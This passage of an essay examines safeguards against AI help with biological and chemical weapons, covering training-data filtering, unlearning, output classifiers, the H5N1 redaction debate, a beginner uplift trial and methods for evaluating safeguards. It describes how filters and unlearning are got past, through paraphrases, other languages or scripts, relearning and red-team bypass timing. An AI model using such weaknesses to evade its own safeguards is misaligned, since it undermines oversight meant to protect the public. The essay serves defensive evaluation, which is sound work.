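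Their own filter classifies every token using the words before and after it, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer and recognise medical text that contains no listed terms. In the version that worked best, they replaced each flagged token with a blank marker. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to leave biology intact.

With the token filter, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With a document filter, it needed about 30 times as much. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other subjects.

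In one study, restoring a model's performance on medical text took only 1.5 times as many tokens of further training after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of chosen text. After token filtering, it took 13 times as many as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues had found document filtering more than ten times as resistant as the safeguards they tested. The two studies used different safeguards, subjects and measures, so the size of document filtering's advantage is still uncertain.

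Two later projects build on this work. *Bergson*, a 2026 paper on tracing what a model learns to its training data, estimates how much each token contributed to a model's score on WMDP biology questions. Leaving out tokens chosen using these estimates increased the model's error about 21 times as much as leaving out random ones. Because the method measures each token's effect on the score, it might catch useful text that a topic classifier would miss. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as it did after filtering alone.

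These models are all small, and medicine is a much broader subject than weapons. It is also unclear how well data filtering works outside ordinary text. Some developers leave out dual-use data when they train models on biological sequences, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes that researchers had not fully tested whether the effect of this filtering lasts through further training.

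### Unlearning the sentences but not the facts

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so a developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model may try unlearning instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They scored exact text by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. They scored facts by asking questions about the content and comparing the answers with the correct ones. As a standard, they also trained a model without the text that the others were supposed to forget. Two of the methods show the difference between wording and facts clearly:

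| Material | Model | Exact text | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News | Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News | After unlearning with NPO | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Harry Potter | Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Harry Potter | Trained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Harry Potter | After unlearning with WHP | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

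NPO treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer, and this version also retrains the model on text it should keep. It left the model less able to reproduce the articles than a model that had never seen them. But the score for facts fell by only 9.3 points, and meeting the standard required a fall of 30.8. WHP, short for "Who's Harry Potter", brought the exact-text score close to the standard but removed only about an eighth of the facts it should have. A model in this state might no longer write "Knead the dough for 10 minutes", but would still answer "ten minutes" if asked how long to knead it.

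Other methods did remove the facts, but they damaged the rest of the model. Plain gradient ascent reduced all three scores to zero. Another version of NPO lowered the score for Harry Potter facts to 25.0, below the standard, but the score for facts the model should keep fell from 66.9 to 44.6. Unlearning can also create something like Bostrom's attention hazard, because if a model becomes abnormally bad at predicting a passage, someone can infer that the developer tried to remove it.

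Newer methods score higher on this benchmark. *GROM* (2026) reports an overall score of 55.93 for news, compared with 49.81 for an earlier method, and 76.20 for Harry Potter, compared with 70.83. But an overall score can't show whether a method removed the facts or only the sentences that stated them.

### Other wordings and languages

In 2026, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning a fact in one language removes it in others. They taught open models new facts, many about invented authors, made the models unlearn them, and then asked about them in up to 174 combinations of language and script. Their measure of what remains is

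R = (p_after − p_never) / (p_before − p_never),

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer: before unlearning, after it, or in a model that never learned the fact. If the three values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then R = 0.4 / 0.8, and half of the access remains.

RMU removed essentially all access in the language it was applied to, but when both the question and the answer were in another language, 36.5% of access remained on average, and 75.4% in the worst language. Unlearning could also fail to carry over between scripts of the same language. After the model unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, the probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi's own script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Rewording an English question also changed how much the model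 revealed.

Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language at once does more damage to other knowledge. They instead unlearn in a few languages, chosen so that the effects should spread to the rest. This reduced the remaining access to the targeted knowledge by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with a simpler way of choosing languages.

In other tests, too, the effect didn't spread reliably. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the test in Spanish and Italian but failed in Hindi script. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found substantial transfer only between languages with similar words, and cites an earlier case in which removing facts about "cheese" left those about "fromage" in place.

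Some of the knowledge can also return without anyone supplying it again. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that researchers could recover unlearned facts, often more easily through questions that required multi-step reasoning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model seemed to have completely forgotten the text it was meant to forget, but relearned much of it from text with similar sentence structure. This suggests that the unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge, whereas a model trained on well-filtered data contains much less of it to recover.

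### Choosing between the three

| | Output filter | Data filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Answers that the filter recognises | Documents or tokens, before the model learns from them | Some of the model's access to what it has learned |
| How it fails | It misses a rewording, or someone runs the model without it | It misses a reworded document, or a user supplies the information | The knowledge survives in other wordings or languages, or returns with further training |
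| What it costs | Computation on every exchange, and blocked questions from legitimate users | Little extra computation, but a new training run to correct mistakes | Much less than retraining, but often damage to related knowledge |

A developer can also make exceptions more easily when it blocks answers than when it removes knowledge. Anthropic could narrow its biology classifier two months after launching Fable 5, and could give vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions. If it had left virology out of the training data, the model would have been less useful to those researchers too. For models that stay on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the training data, then giving trusted users a model with access to a database of the missing material. A vaccine laboratory could then benefit from the filtered model's ability to use information it reads, which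 is a weakness in an open model.

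## What a filter in biology and chemistry should be meant to achieve

Output filters, data filtering and unlearning all leave some information accessible to some users, so a developer has to decide what a filter is for before anyone can judge whether it works. Letting the bread paraphrase through with all six steps and ten numbers could be a complete failure or exactly what the developer intended, depending on that purpose.

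A filter could have any of these five aims:

| Aim | Suitable filter | Test of success | Does a surviving paraphrase count as failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model reproducing a specified text or sequence | Exact-match filter, with sequences converted to a standard form first | A search of the answers finds nothing on the list | No |
| Keep usable detail out of any one answer | Meaning-based classifier that reads the request and answer together | Rubric scores stay low in every wording and language tested | Yes, if it keeps the detail |
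| Limit what a person learns across many answers | Classifier, plus monitoring of related conversations | Total leakage from a long series of questions stays under a cap | Yes, and so might a series of harmless-looking fragments |
| Deny uplift beyond public sources | Classifier aimed at help that people can't easily get elsewhere | People with the filtered model do no better than people with only public sources | Only if it helps someone do more than public sources would |
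| Slow misuse and make it visible | Classifiers, plus account bans, human review and quick repairs | Red teamers need a long time for each answer, and the developer notices them | Not by itself, but a cheap, repeatable way of getting paraphrases does |

Two of these aims can conflict when the hazardous information is already widely published. A developer that wants no usable detail in any answer has to block a paraphrase of it, but one that wants only to deny uplift can let the paraphrase through. If the information is secret, both would block the paraphrase.

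A developer that wants to slow misuse can accept that a filter occasionally lets a paraphrase through, as long as getting it takes the user a lot of time and leaves a record. An exact-match filter won't keep the content from a determined user, but it can help with the record, because repeated matches with a listed text give the developer a reason to look at the account.

The tests also differ in how much effort they take. A program can search answers for a listed string almost instantly, while measuring uplift in laboratory work can take months and require many volunteers.

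### Publishing a result without its method

Scientists argued about how much detail to withhold long before chatbots existed. In 2011, two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted one to *Nature*. American officials asked an expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers before publication.

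In December 2011, the government announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes.

The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an article in which board members explained why they had advised publishing research on the virus without its method. They considered the potential harm unusually large, because a version of the virus that spread between people and remained as deadly could cause a pandemic. But they also wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, so that governments could prepare. They believed that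 publishing only the result would achieve most of the benefit at much less risk. They acknowledged that such advice was unprecedented in the life sciences.

Scientists also disagreed about the size of the danger. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, and 340 of them (59%) were fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that some scientists thought this figure far too high because it left out people with mild infections or no symptoms. If there were nine such people for every confirmed case, the death rate would be about 6%. Other scientists replied that blood surveys supported estimates of 30% to 80%.

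Critics of redaction thought it would slow the science needed to prepare for a pandemic. The government planned to share the details securely with people who had a legitimate need for them, but such a system works best for scientists who already have a reputation in the field. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, quoted in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), was worried about the others, because he thought the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem.

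### The board changes its advice

In February 2012, the researchers presented more data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. WHO then advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The NSABB met again in March to consider revised versions of both papers, unpublished data on the virus in the wild, and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

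The majority concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described didn't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the findings could improve flu monitoring in animals and people and help with decisions about vaccine stockpiles. They worried that other countries might become less willing to cooperate if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information.

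The minority thought Fouchier's paper could help someone cause harm immediately. They read it as describing viruses that spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the public-health benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and monitoring systems couldn't detect a dangerous new strain quickly enough. Focusing on the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones.

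The board members therefore disagreed about facts as well as values. All 18 voting members had the same manuscript and could question its authors, but couldn't agree whether it would enable misuse. A developer that asks experts to label examples for a biology classifier can expect similar disagreements, and the classifier will learn whichever view the labels reflect.

Both sides still wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who needed them. The government had said in December that it was working on one, but in March the board still described it as an urgent need with unresolved and difficult legal questions. Some AI developers are now trying to solve much the same problem by offering biologists vetted access.

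Both papers came out in 2012. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that people continued to disagree about what the experiments had demonstrated. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had sat on the board, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. Because the methods became public, nobody can find out whether redaction would have prevented harm or delayed useful work.

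### Who can use a method

The H5N1 methods would probably have been most useful to people who already worked with influenza viruses. But they might also have been able to work out much of the redacted detail themselves, since the NSABB noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. Complete beginners would have struggled even with the full papers. Redaction would therefore have protected best against people with enough training to follow the methods but not enough to devise them.

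Beginners struggle partly because they lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that text doesn't convey. A bread recipe may give a kneading time of ten minutes, but an experienced baker stops when the dough feels smooth and springy. Most people learn that feel by handling dough and having someone correct them. In a biology laboratory, tacit knowledge includes keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

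An output filter can't block practical skills that the text doesn't contain. A leaked paraphrase lacks them too, which is a reason to think it will often do less harm than its rubric score suggests. But a chatbot can also help people acquire skills, for example by looking at a photograph of someone's failed dough and explaining what went wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

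### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to groups of 77 and 76. Both groups could use the internet, but only the group of 77 could also use AI models, the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use such models.

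Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three of these made up what Hong and colleagues call the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type common in gene therapy, chosen as a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. Participants were given an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

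Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore does not rule out uplift from the models.

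Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they added after the trial, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

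In one task, growing cells, the researchers expected the tacit knowledge to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the beginners with only the internet succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. People can apparently learn some of what a text can't convey fairly easily from videos, which a filter on a chatbot's answers doesn't affect.

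The AI models also made mistakes that beginners would struggle to catch. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, these participants came to see the models as less helpful, while those in the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

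The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so the difference between the groups estimates how much uplift a filter could have removed. A filter would have had nothing to remove if the models made no difference. At the top of the confidence interval, where the models multiplied success by 2.62, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 17%, and a filter could have prevented most of those successes.

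Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The AI models in their study date from mid-2025, newer ones are more capable, and people may have become better at using them. However, participants didn't have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone.

### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic has taken a more cautious view of its newer models. It assesses them against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

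Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the underlying model above CB-1 but below CB-2. In the summary, Anthropic says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it says that this is hard to establish with full confidence and that, as a precaution, it has treated earlier models as having them.

To test the model, Anthropic had experts use a version without the usual safeguards to develop dangerous scenarios, then rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave it a median rating of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

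In another exercise, biologists with PhDs worked with specialists in using AI models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Teams with a plant-disease expert scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, though a comparison group without the model would have been better evidence than their own estimate.

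Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures the model had guessed. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners' difficulty in spotting such errors may explain why models can do well in tests but help beginners less.

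Test scores are weak evidence that a model helps beginners. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their performance on the same questions, and those models didn't significantly increase the share of beginners who completed the core sequence.

The trial and Anthropic's assessment are compatible. They concern models released about a year apart, and Hong and colleagues measured beginners' hands-on work, while Anthropic's experts mostly rated plans. The trial's confidence interval also includes a substantial effect. A developer that can't rule out that its model has reached CB-1 has a reason to add safeguards without waiting for proof, although this reasoning can justify restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary.

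Anthropic has found the CB-2 verdict increasingly hard to reach. In June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that the decision for Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the September verdict depended on labour-intensive tests with people.

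The two thresholds need different filters. To keep a beginner from making a known weapon, a classifier can concentrate on detailed, practical help with a limited number of agents. Well-resourced groups are more likely to want help with advanced research, much of which looks like legitimate science. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state already has trained staff, so it would gain little from a protocol written for beginners. Blocking help with advanced research requires a much broader filter, and Anthropic added one even though it judged that its models were below CB-2.

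The fallback model needs its own safeguards. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Switching models reduces the help available for advanced research but doesn't by itself keep a beginner from getting help with a known weapon.

### Stating the aim and testing it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers say what a safeguard must achieve before they test it. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

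1. State the requirement, preferably with the kinds of attackers and the assumptions it covers.
2. Describe the safeguards, including any that keep people from getting access at all and any that maintain the protection over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outsiders.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new ways to get past them.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

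A requirement such as "the filter must block bread recipes" doesn't specify an attacker, so testers can't tell whether the filter has failed if a professional baker gets past it after six months. A better requirement would be that a beginner working for up to two weeks without a baker's help must not get all ten numbers. Testers could then recruit beginners, give them two weeks and score what they get.

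The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar process in which AI developers choose a target for the risk that remains after safeguards, then test whether the safeguards achieve it, both separately and together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends presenting the result as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer can argue that a weaker model isn't capable of giving dangerous help, but the argument for a more capable model has to depend on the safeguards.

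Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out what such an argument might look like. Some of them work at AISI. They measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Red teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each person has obtained after each hour of work.
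3. The developer adds time for other obstacles, such as having to open a new account after a ban.
4. A model of attackers' behaviour converts these delays into an estimate of risk.

For the fourth step, let a be the number of serious attempts each year and D the damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how much time people are willing to spend, and let p(t) be the chance of success after time t. The expected annual damage is

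R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

and the uplift is R with the guarded model minus R with no model at all. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unrestricted model. If it takes E(r) extra days to get them past the safeguards, someone with the guarded model needs r/Q + E(r) days to have the same chance of success.

Suppose 100 people a year try to work out a bakery's secret recipe, and everyone who persists long enough succeeds. Each needs 60 answers. An unrestricted model lets them get three a day, so the work takes 20 days, and 70 people persist that long. A filter adds half a day per answer, so the work takes 50 days, and ten people persist. Without any model, they could find the recipe by experimenting in their kitchens for 70 days, and four would do so. The unrestricted model therefore adds 66 successes a year, and the filtered model adds six.

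If the filter added a full day per answer, the work would take 80 days. A persistent user would still get every detail, but experimenting would be quicker than asking the model, so the model would provide no uplift. A filter can therefore let paraphrases through and still achieve the aim of denying uplift, if it makes them slow enough to get.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is simple and that its inputs are very uncertain. It assumes that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Hong and colleagues found signs that AI models saved time in the cell-growing task, but they also found that the models misled people about materials, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also works poorly where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because there is little opportunity to delay the attacker or respond.

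The developer in their example keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with made-up inputs, the safeguards suddenly failed against everyone, and the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit. A correction within a month would be quick enough in that case, but far too slow for a threat that takes only days to carry out.

### If the information is public anyway

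Critics of biology filters often argue that anyone can find the same information in a library or online. This is the right objection if a filter is meant to deny uplift beyond public sources, and it can be tested using the control group in Hong and colleagues' trial, which had only the internet. That group completed the core sequence about as often as the other participants, which gives the objection some support for beginners and mid-2025 models.

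Public information can still be hard to use. A beginner may not know which of 50 bread recipes is reliable, what "prove" means or why the dough has collapsed. A model can answer such questions by finding, combining and explaining sources. The higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps suggest that this helps people get further even if they don't finish. Anthropic also claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities not available anywhere else, though it bases this on its own assessments.

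The objection therefore succeeds against blocking textbook facts in isolation, such as how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. It is much weaker against a filter on tailored advice and troubleshooting, because readers can't ask a public source follow-up questions. A developer that relies on this distinction should compare what people can do with its filtered model to what they can do with public sources, and repeat the comparison as the model and the sources improve.

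### If a leaky filter gives false assurance

A filter that misses paraphrases might make a system more dangerous if people trust it too much. For example, a developer might release a more capable model because the filter blocks every text on its list. This concern is valid whenever the developer claims that information is gone but has tested only for exact wording.

A leaky filter can still be useful. In the bakery example, the filter that added half a day per answer prevented 60 of the 66 extra successes. The important thing is that the developer knows how much gets through and says so. Anthropic, for instance, describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low but "still not negligible", a claim that outsiders can dispute.

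Adding more filters can also give developers false assurance. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if both were trained on similar examples, the same paraphrase may get past both, and the pair could still miss nearly 10%. Developers therefore have to test the filters together, and keep testing them after release, when many more people will be trying to get past them.

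### If a broad filter does more harm than it prevents

A broad filter delays students, doctors and researchers every day to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Suppose it blocks ten million harmless questions a year at a cost of $1 each, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The filter is worth having if it reduces the annual chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 100,000.

On these figures, almost any filter seems worthwhile, but the calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so the answer depends on guesses. Blocking a question can also do far more than $1 of harm if it delays a diagnosis or a vaccine. The NSABB's majority similarly warned that withholding research could weaken preparations for a natural pandemic.

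A broad filter should be compared with a narrower one, category by category, because comparing it with no filter is misleading. Blocking textbook facts prevents almost no harm, so it isn't justified if it hinders legitimate work even slightly. Blocking detailed help with making a dangerous virus easier to spread may be justified even if it seriously hinders some researchers, especially if they can apply for vetted access.

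The hard cases are in between, where the same answer could help a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. A developer could start from the board's 2012 standard, which favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The developer would then need a specific reason to block each category of biology, and would have to reconsider the block when new evidence arrived, as the board did within four months.
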